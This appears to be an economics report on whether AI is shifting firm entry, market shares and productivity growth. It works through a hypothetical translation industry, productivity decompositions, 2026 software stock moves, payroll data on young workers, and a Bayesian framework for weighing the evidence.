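A hypothetical industry has 100 translators. Bureau A employs 45 and bureau B employs 35, who each produce 100 pages a month. Bureau C employs the other 20, who each produce 50. Three years later, C has closed and a new bureau, D, has 20 translators who use AI to produce 150 pages each. A has grown to 50 translators who produce 120 pages each, while B has shrunk to 30 who still produce 100. Every bureau charges the same price per page.

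| Measure | Result in the example | How fast it moves | If A then buys D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of young firms | Rises from 0% to 25% | Within months, or years if customers have long contracts | Returns to 0% |
| Incumbent exit | One of three bureaus closes | Slowly, because a firm can lose sales for years before it closes | No change if D's office stays open |
| Turnover among the largest firms | None, because A is still the largest | Slowly, because an entrant has to outgrow established leaders | A grows without winning a customer |
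| Share of workers in young firms | Rises from 0% to 20% | Over several years, as new firms hire | Returns to 0% |

When new firms need few employees, their share of an industry's workers can badly understate how much they have displaced older firms. If new bureaus have sales of $500,000 per employee and older ones have $150,000, new bureaus with 10% of the industry's sales employ only about 3% of its workers.

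Young firms' share of employment also depends on how long a firm counts as young, which Foster and colleagues define as less than five years. If each year's new firms employ 2% of workers and keep them, young firms always employ 10%. If entry then doubles permanently, their share rises by two points a year until it reaches 20% and stops there, even if new firms keep replacing incumbents. In the same study, whose data end in 2013, young firms' share of high-tech workers rose in the 1990s and fell sharply after 2000, while their share in other industries declined gradually. An AI effect would have to reverse that decline. The Census Bureau's tables by firm age for 2025 are not due until autumn 2027.

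Mergers can hide displacement or look like displacement when none has happened. Foster and colleagues count a firm as new only if all its establishments are new, and as an exit only if all its establishments close. This keeps a merger from being miscounted as a firm's birth or death, but a merger can still move workers from a young firm to an old one. When SpaceX bought Cursor, for example, a young company's staff and sales passed to a much older one, though no programmer had to change products.

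A buyout can have the opposite effect on lists of large companies. 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), a Chinese report on American software shares, mentions unconfirmed talks by the private equity firm Silver Lake to buy Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. If such a deal took Workday private, the company would disappear from rankings of listed companies even if it kept all its customers.

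### Splitting productivity growth between firms

Even when young firms do take market share, national productivity may hardly change. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, provide a formula for calculating how much each group of firms contributes:

productivity growth = *W* + *R* + *e*(*P*ₑ − *P*₂) + *x*(*P*₁ − *P*ₓ)

Productivity is measured in natural logarithms, and a log point is a difference of 0.01, or about 1%. *W* is the change in the simple average productivity of survivors, the firms present in both periods. *R* measures reallocation among survivors as the change in the covariance between their size and productivity, which rises when employment shifts from less productive survivors to more productive ones.

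The last two terms cover entry and exit. *e* is the entrants' share of workers at the end, and *x* is the exiting firms' share at the start. *P*ₑ and *P*ₓ are the average productivity of entrants and exiting firms, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the survivors' averages at the start and the end, all weighted by workers. The next table applies the formula to the four bureaus.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Log points |
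|---|---|---|
| Gains within survivors | A improves by 18.2 and B by 0, for an average of 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Reallocation among survivors | Weighting A and B by their workers gives 11.4 instead of 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Entry | D is 29.2 above the survivors and has 20% of workers | 5.8 |
| Exit | C was 69.3 below the survivors and had 20% of workers | 13.9 |
| Total | | 31.1 |

C's closure adds more than twice as much as D's arrival. However, the formula splits up the total without identifying causes. If competition from D forced C to close and pushed A to improve, D was responsible for far more than 5.8 log points.

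In a whole economy, even very productive new firms add little to the entry term unless they employ enough workers. Entrants with 2% of workers and twice the survivors' productivity add 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4 log points. Entrants with 0.1% of workers and ten times the survivors' productivity add 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.2 log points.

Averaging logarithms gives too little weight to extremely productive firms. Melitz and Polanec's appendix has a version that measures productivity in ordinary units, which corresponds to actual output per worker. In that version, the same entrants add about 2.0% and 0.9%. It is a better guide to the effect of a few exceptional AI companies.

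Even a 0.9% gain would be hard to detect. Spread over five years, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, far less than the usual quarterly variation. Producing that gain would also take many more such companies than exist today. In the United States, 0.1% of private-sector employees is about 136,000 people, or the staff of roughly 190 companies the size of Cursor. Each company would need ten times the usual value added per worker, not just ten times the revenue.

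Most entrants contribute much less. Melitz and Polanec applied the formula to Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when the country was moving to a market economy and labour productivity rose by 50 log points. By 2000, firms that had entered since 1995 employed 23% of workers. They lowered productivity growth by 2.3 log points because they were less productive than the survivors. Exits added 7.7 log points. Survivors added 44.9, of which about 12 came from reallocation.

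An older formula attributes 9.9 log points of growth to the same entrants. It compares their productivity in 2000 with the average for all firms in 1995, so the result includes progress that nearly every firm had made. A claim about new firms' share of growth is therefore hard to judge without knowing which firms the researchers compared them with and which year's data they used for the comparison.

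The length of the period also affects the result. Foster and colleagues applied the Melitz–Polanec formula to American high-tech industries one year at a time and found only a modest contribution from entry and exit together. But in yearly data a firm is an entrant only in its first year. If it then grows quickly and takes customers from incumbents, the formula counts the gain under survivors, mostly as reallocation.

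### Who gained from earlier AI

Two studies of AI before ChatGPT had different results. In the manufacturing study by McElheran and colleagues, young firms coped better than old ones with the early losses from industrial AI. Among younger factories, labour productivity grew about 2% faster between 2017 and 2021 in those one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use. Start-ups with strategies aimed at growth did particularly well.

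But the same study found advantages for large firms. They were more likely to adopt AI, and its benefits seemed to spread between their factories. By one estimate, factories that didn't use AI had 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. That estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss at adopting factories, and both are implausibly large as averages for the whole sector. The growth results also leave out firms that closed, so they may make early adoption look safer than it was.

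Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that investment in AI was linked to faster growth, and that the link was much stronger among firms that were already large. They studied listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, and measured investment in AI by the share of employees whose résumés showed AI skills. A firm whose share rose by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20% more growth in sales and 18% more in employment.

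Sales per worker did not change significantly. The companies grew by developing new products, with more trademarks and product patents, rather than by producing the same things with fewer people. Faster growth appeared two to three years after the investment, with no sign of it beforehand, which makes it less likely that these firms were already growing faster.

Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. The largest firm's market share rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of investment, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Total sales in those industries also grew faster, so the largest firms did not grow only by taking sales from rivals.

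The findings are compatible, since young firms can find AI easier to adopt while large firms have more data to use with it. Neither study is much evidence about who gains now, because companies in the 2010s had to hire scarce specialists to build systems that made predictions from their own data. Today a new firm can rent a model that already writes, programs and translates, which removes part of the advantage that Babina and colleagues attribute to size.

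### Market shares in business software

The closest thing to a direct measure of displacement for 2026 is a September survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm. According to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese review of the business software industry, 55% of companies' new spending on AI came from new budgets and 22% from existing software budgets. Of those 22 percentage points, 13 stayed with the same supplier, for example when a customer upgraded to a version of Microsoft Office with AI. The other 9 went to AI-native start-ups.

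These figures describe what incumbents lost from existing budgets, but market share also depends on who received the new money. Suppose customers spend $1,000 on software, all from incumbents, and then start spending $100 on AI in the proportions Menlo found. Of that $100, $22 comes out of the original $1,000, so total spending rises to $1,078. Start-ups take $9 of the $22. Their share of the market is then 0.8% if incumbents receive all the other AI spending, and 8.1% if start-ups also receive the $78 of new money.

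Revenue figures suggest that the start-ups' share is still small. 钛媒体 gives annual run rates of more than $400 million for Sierra (customer service), $1 billion for Cognition (programming), more than $200 million for Legora (law) and $300 million for Glean (searching company documents), about $1.9 billion in total. Sierra, Cognition and Legora each doubled their run rates in six months or less.

The research firm Gartner expects the world market for business applications to grow by 13.3% a year from $385 billion in 2024, which implies about $494 billion in 2026. The four start-ups' combined run rate is 0.4% of that, and about 3% of one year's market growth. The comparison is rough, since Gartner's category may not include all their products, but it shows how start-ups can double their sales in months while incumbents' sales keep rising.

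Incumbents have also been quick to add AI. In research reported by 钛媒体, 184 of 186 business software groups had put AI into their products by November 2026. The number selling a separate AI product rose by 36 in a year, to 130. But only 48 had disclosed their AI revenue, so it is less clear how many customers are paying for AI.

The largest losses may be outside software. In a March 2026 survey by the investment bank Jefferies, 71% of chief information officers said they would probably cut spending on IT services and outside contractors to pay for AI, while only 12% expected to cut back-office software. If they cut spending on services, consulting firms could lose business to AI even if software companies' market shares stay the same. The gains might also go to other established companies, and then the share of young firms would not rise.

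### Software share prices in 2026

Investors briefly expected much worse for software companies. The S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26% between late January and April (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). Some commentators called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription.

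A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall before a company loses any customers. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year. If investors want a return of 8% and expect profits to grow by 3% a year indefinitely, the company is worth $100 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $2 billion. If they lower the expected growth rate to 1.25%, its value falls by 26%, to $1.48 billion, although its customers and current profits are the same. Its value would fall just as much if investors instead began to want a return of 9.75% for reasons unrelated to AI.

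Sunil describes two main fears behind the fall in prices. Customers might use AI to build their own software, and companies with fewer employees might need fewer subscriptions. Either could ruin an incumbent without any start-up gaining a customer, so the fall was not a clear forecast that new firms would displace old ones.

Profits did not fall in the months that followed. The sector's shares were still down 22% for the year on 23 July. But by late August, 13 software companies in the S&P 500 had reported their latest results, and only one had lower revenue than analysts expected, according to Cailian Press. Forecasts of the sector's profit growth for 2026 rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October. On 6 October the index reached its highest level since November 2025.

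Much of the recovery was a change in expectations. 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026), a Chinese market report, covers 49 software companies from the end of June to early October. Their median share price rose by 45%, but median earnings per share rose by only 8%. The price investors paid per dollar of expected earnings rose by 32%.

Smaller companies may have recovered less. In 钛媒体's review, an equal-weighted index of 153 business software companies fell by 23.8% and then rose by 25.0% from its low by 10 November, leaving it about 5% below where it started. The S&P index gives more weight to large companies. Cybersecurity companies, some of whose share prices more than doubled, also helped lift the S&P index.

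Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported for Reuters that several analysts concluded from higher profit forecasts that the fears had been largely overstated. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, calls the sell-off a "misguided panic". The results so far support these views about 2026, but higher share prices are no better as evidence against future displacement than lower ones were as evidence for it. According to Sunil's publication, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said the real test could come in late 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat.

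Revenue from existing customers is a better measure. If customers who paid a company $100 million last year pay it $90 million this year, the company has kept 90% of their spending. A fall in that percentage is a real loss, but it takes a survey of the customers to find out whether they moved to a start-up, wrote their own software or needed fewer subscriptions.

### Suppliers behind the new firms

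Where start-ups do take customers, much of the money may go to the companies that supply their AI models. Bena and colleagues also rated AI-native start-ups by how much their main product depends on outside AI. Reliance was high at 43.8% of them and low at 5.2%. The other 51.0% had medium reliance, meaning they combined outside models with substantial technology or data of their own. Only 1.3% of AI-native start-ups were building core models or the infrastructure for them.

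A market can become less concentrated among the firms that serve customers and more concentrated among their suppliers. Suppose customers spend $100 million on translation, and 40 new bureaus take $40 million of it from older ones. If the new bureaus pay $24 million of that to two model developers, they keep $16 million as value added. Data on translation sales would show 40 small firms displacing incumbents. They would not show that most of the $40 million went to the two developers, because the statistics count developers' revenue in another industry.

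Incumbents depend on the same suppliers. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, expects to pay Anthropic about $300 million in 2026 to use its models, according to 钛媒体. It also owns shares in Anthropic and is developing models of its own.

How much model suppliers can charge depends on how easily their customers can switch. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, says that language models have become a commodity, which would keep prices close to cost and leave more of the gains with start-ups and their customers. Palantir buys models, so it benefits if others agree. The start-ups in Bena and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, and some firms have since reduced their dependence on suppliers by adapting open models, as Cursor did. To find out who is gaining, researchers would need to track model prices and start-ups' profit margins as well as their market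 share.

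## Weighing the signals against productivity statistics

New business creation in the United States jumped about two years before productivity growth picked up in 2022, but both happened too early for generative AI to be the main cause. Some changes among firms fit an AI explanation better, but they date from 2023 onwards, too late to be early signs of the pickup.

### The two records side by side

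The table compares annual growth in nonfarm business productivity with the main changes in firm data. The 2021–24 productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the revised 2025 figure from Used Car News, and the latest figure from Mutikani.

| Year | Productivity growth | Changes among firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% | Business applications run 54% above their 2018–19 level |
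| 2022 | −1.5% | Births of employer firms jump in the year to March |
| 2023 | 2.0% | Applications grow slightly faster in AI-exposed sectors, but the gap soon fades |
| 2024 | 3.0% | The gap returns and is significant from May; new firms in two exposed sectors are about 6% smaller than those of 2023 |
| 2025 | 2.1% | Monthly applications rise from 385,555 in January to 513,819 in September |
| 2026 | 2.4% (year to the third quarter) | Applications peak in July; those with planned wages fall in October to their lowest since April 2020 |

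In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson treats productivity's rise and fall during the pandemic as mostly a measurement effect. Longer averages are more informative. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, so growth has only returned to its long-run average.

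The 0.7-point increase in productivity growth since mid-2022 could be noise. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, its average over the roughly 16 quarters since then has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the increase is only about one and a half standard errors. Analysts also chose mid-2022 as the starting point after seeing the data, which may make the trend look stronger than it is.

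The AI-related changes among firms also became known only after a delay. The Census Bureau published applications by sector throughout 2024, but Gallacher's analysis of the gap between exposed sectors and others appeared in 2026, as did Bowen's figures on the size of new firms. By then, official statistics had shown two years of faster productivity growth.

### The argument over 2025

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect on national productivity was finally visible. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade. A revision had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters still expected gross domestic product to have grown at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter. If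 fewer workers had produced that output, output per worker must have been higher.

The first official figures, published in March, showed productivity growth of 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average, and 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Revisions later that month lowered these to 2.1% and 2.5%. Brynjolfsson's estimate was therefore close for growth over the course of the year but too high for the annual average. The fourth quarter was weaker than forecasters had expected. Nonfarm business output, a narrower measure than gross domestic product, grew that quarter at a rate of 2.6% in the first estimate and 1.5% in the second.

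Other economists came to share his view that AI was contributing. According to Imas, Jason Furman had been sceptical but changed his mind after the March data. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed to information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown thought that earlier job cuts had probably corrected overhiring during the pandemic, but that explanation became less convincing as the cuts continued through a boom.

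Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, estimated that AI added about 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025. Imas also summarises a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. If the other 20% or so were of average size and AI had raised productivity by 5% at each, overall productivity would have risen by about 1% over three years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year.

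Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began too early. Besides business formation, he points to a rise in the number of people changing jobs at about that time. People who move to jobs that suit them better can raise productivity without any new technology. He adds that AI may be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

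The 2026 data have supported each view in turn. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that the estimate of first-quarter productivity growth had fallen from 0.8% to 0.3% at an annual rate. In September, dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps By 1.4% In Q2, Unrevised From Preliminary Estimate* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%. By December that estimate had risen to 2.1%, and third-quarter growth was estimated at 4.9%. An analyst could have declared the boom over in June and under way again in December, but growth over the year to the third quarter was close to its average since 2022.

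It is also unclear whether high productivity caused weak hiring or the reverse. Mutikani suggests that higher productivity could explain why employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. But firms that are nervous about the economy may put off hiring and ask existing staff to do more, which raises output per hour for a while without AI.

### What finance chiefs report

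Researchers can ask managers directly how much AI has changed their firms. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives at US firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026.

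The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated a second estimate from the answers. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.3% and reduced its staff by 0.1%, revenue per employee rose by about 0.4%. Calculated this way, the gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% elsewhere, well below the 1.8% that executives reported.

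Baslandze and colleagues think that the extra revenue is probably still to come, and that revenue does not yet reflect improvements in quality. Executives may also overestimate the benefits. In an experiment by the research organisation METR, which Imas describes, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The study was small and used tools from early 2025, but it shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

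Gains of 0.4% to 0.8% across the whole economy would account for much of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth since the 2010s. But the rise began three years before the period the survey covers. Firms may also have taken some of the revenue from competitors, which would raise their own revenue per employee but not their industry's.

The survey results look more like ordinary diffusion than a transformation. The median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee for a firm with 118 employees. In answers weighted to represent the whole economy, executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected cuts and smaller ones expected modest growth, which would move some employment towards small firms even if no new firms entered the market.

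### AI adoption and productivity by sector

If AI had caused the faster growth, productivity should have improved most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this with a Census Bureau survey of AI adoption in 2025. He multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked to get its contribution to national productivity growth. He then subtracted the contribution in 2007–19 from the contribution in 2019–25.

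Sectors with higher adoption improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with low adoption and a large acceleration. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against leaving retail out, because dropping an inconvenient sector after seeing the results can make almost any pattern look convincing.

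The method is better suited to explaining national growth than to detecting AI. A one-point rise in productivity growth adds 0.1 points to the contribution of a sector with 10% of all hours, but only 0.02 points to that of a sector with 2%. A small sector could therefore benefit greatly from AI and hardly affect the correlation. About half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT, so remote work and the pandemic could have produced some of the differences.

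According to Syverson, past technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and growth reached nearly 3% a year in 1995–2004. The recent increase of 0.7 points is smaller, but if it lasted ten years, output per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data on young workers provide a faster signal than most firm data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10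 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work. This pattern is harder to explain by high interest rates, which should not affect 24-year-olds and 45-year-olds in the same occupation so differently.

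The first version of the study came out in August 2025 with data through July, a much shorter delay than for official data on new establishments. But the payroll signal did not change much earlier than entry did. According to Imas, when the researchers controlled for factors that affected each firm as a whole, the link between AI exposure and employment became statistically significant only in 2024. Business applications also began to grow significantly faster in exposed sectors that year.

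The payroll results are better than Gallacher's at ruling out remote work as an explanation, since the gap remains after controlling for it. However, the gap shrinks after controlling for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Some differences between exposed and other occupations also predate ChatGPT. A study by Frank and colleagues, which Imas summarises, found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not causal.

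The ADP sample also includes few firms with under ten employees and no firms founded after January 2021. If graduates who would once have joined a large software company now join start-ups, the sample captures the drop in hiring at the large company but misses the start-up jobs. Like business applications, hiring partly reflects expectations. An employer may stop hiring junior translators because it expects AI to do their work next year, whether or not that turns out to be true.

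### What entry would have suggested in 1999, 2021 and 2024

To test entry as an early signal, suppose an analyst had used it to predict productivity on three past dates.

| Date | Evidence from entry | Natural conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Start-ups had gained importance in high-tech industries during the decade | A productivity boom is coming | The boom had begun in 1995, and high-tech productivity growth fell sharply after 2000 |
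| 2021 | Applications were 54% above their 2018–19 level | Many new employers will follow, with productivity gains several years later | New employers rose much less than applications; productivity grew faster than in the 2010s during the expected dip |
| 2024 | Total applications were still high, but likely-employer applications had fallen about 5% in a year | AI is having little effect on entry | Total applications reached a record in 2026; AI's role is still unclear |

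In 1999 the analyst would have been right that there was a boom, but late in noticing it. National productivity grew quickly until 2004, so a forecast of several more good years would have been right, but one based on the six-year lag would have dated the largest gains too late. The analyst also could not have used data on business applications, because that series begins in July 2004.

The data on new businesses arrived quickly in 2021, and some of those businesses were real, but crediting AI for the surge would have been wrong. Online retail and remote work explain it much better. It's too early to judge the forecast of faster productivity growth in 2026–28.

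In 2024, which turned out to be the best year for productivity since the pandemic, national entry totals gave little reason to suspect an AI effect. A comparison of sectors would have shown entry growing faster in those exposed to AI from the spring, but remote work could also explain that. Across the three cases, entry was late once, misleading about AI once, and ambiguous once. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they don't support calling entry a reliable leading indicator of AI's effects.

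### Combining the signals

When no single signal is reliable, the best approach is to compare how well each explanation predicts the evidence. Researchers should write down the explanations before looking at new data. Otherwise, they can easily count a rise in entry as evidence of AI start-ups and a fall as evidence that AI favours large firms.

Suppose an analyst begins with a 10% probability that a transformation by AI is under way, 50% that AI is spreading like ordinary business software, and 40% that AI is having no noticeable effect on firms. These numbers are illustrative. The analyst then learns that applications to start businesses have grown faster in sectors exposed to AI, and estimates how likely this growth would be under each explanation. To get the new probabilities, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding likelihood, then divides each result by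 the sum of all three.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the observation | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Ordinary diffusion | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% |
| No AI effect | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 29% |

The weights add up to 0.42, so the new probability of transformative AI is 0.05 ÷ 0.42, or about 12%. The probability that AI is having some effect rises from 60% to 71%. But ordinary diffusion is still five times as likely as transformative AI, because the observation was equally likely under both. More evidence of the same kind would not change that ratio.

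The likelihoods are judgements, so other values are worth trying. If remote work would probably have produced the same gap between sectors, the likelihood under "no AI effect" might be 0.45 instead of 0.3. The probability of no AI effect then falls only from 40% to 38%, so the observation is very weak evidence of an AI effect.

Signals that share a cause should count only once. A founder who registers a company with the state usually requests a federal tax number too, so state registrations and federal applications largely count the same people. Once federal applications have risen, a rise in state registrations is likely under every explanation and should barely change the probabilities. Suppose the analyst also sees more state registrations and more companies with a single founder, and gives each the same likelihoods as before. Treating all three signals as independent would count much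 of the same evidence twice and lower the probability of no AI effect to 13%.

Signals from different sources can also overlap. Weak graduate hiring and rising business applications may not be separate evidence of AI, because some graduates who can't find jobs may start businesses. Anything that reduces hiring in office jobs could then produce both. The second signal should therefore be weighed by its probability under each explanation, given the first.

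The analyst should also decide in advance what would change the conclusion, specifying the data series, the threshold and the date. The Yale Budget Lab, which Imas quotes, recommends preregistering the areas where AI's effects should appear. In December 2026, for example, an analyst might write that an average of 36,000 projected business formations a month in 2027, just above the actual level in 2005, would raise the probability of a large AI effect. A shrinking gap between AI-exposed and other sectors as models improve would lower that probability.

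### Observations that would separate ordinary from transformative AI

The most useful observations are those that would be unlikely under ordinary diffusion. The table lists four, with rough predictions from the history of earlier technologies and the free-entry model.

| Observation | Ordinary diffusion | Transformative AI | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected formations | Rise modestly in exposed industries | Rise sharply in most industries, unless large firms gain most | 27,867 in October, 22% below the 2005 level |
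| Value added per worker at new firms | Somewhat above that of older firms | Several times that of older firms, even after counting failures and contractors | No representative data |
| National output and productivity | Productivity growth rises by up to about 1.5 points | Both grow faster than after any earlier technology | Productivity up 2.4% over the year |
| Spread across industries | Gains mainly in office-based services | Gains in most industries, including those that produce goods | Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, by the first estimate |

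The manufacturing figure comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence, but manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.4% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025.

Output has to rise along with productivity because cutting hours can raise productivity by itself. If an economy produces the same output with 10% fewer hours, productivity rises by 11%, but people have nothing extra to consume. The growth also has to reach industries that use AI, not just those that build it. By 2025, according to Syverson, investment in AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national statistics, and building data centres raises output whether or not their customers become more productive.

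Prices can help distinguish better technology from a boom in spending. Higher demand tends to raise output and prices together, whereas AI that makes an industry more productive should increase the quantity it sells while lowering its prices relative to other industries' prices. A boom in legal translation would therefore be better evidence of AI's effect if prices were falling than if they were rising.

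In the invented example, suppose the analyst tests whether projected formations, entrants' value added and national output all rise sharply across many industries within three years. The analyst gives this outcome a likelihood of 0.3 under transformative AI, 0.01 under ordinary diffusion and 0.005 under no AI effect. If it happens, the probability of transformative AI rises from 12% to 83%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 9%, because a transformation could take longer than three years or happen inside large firms without a rise in formations.
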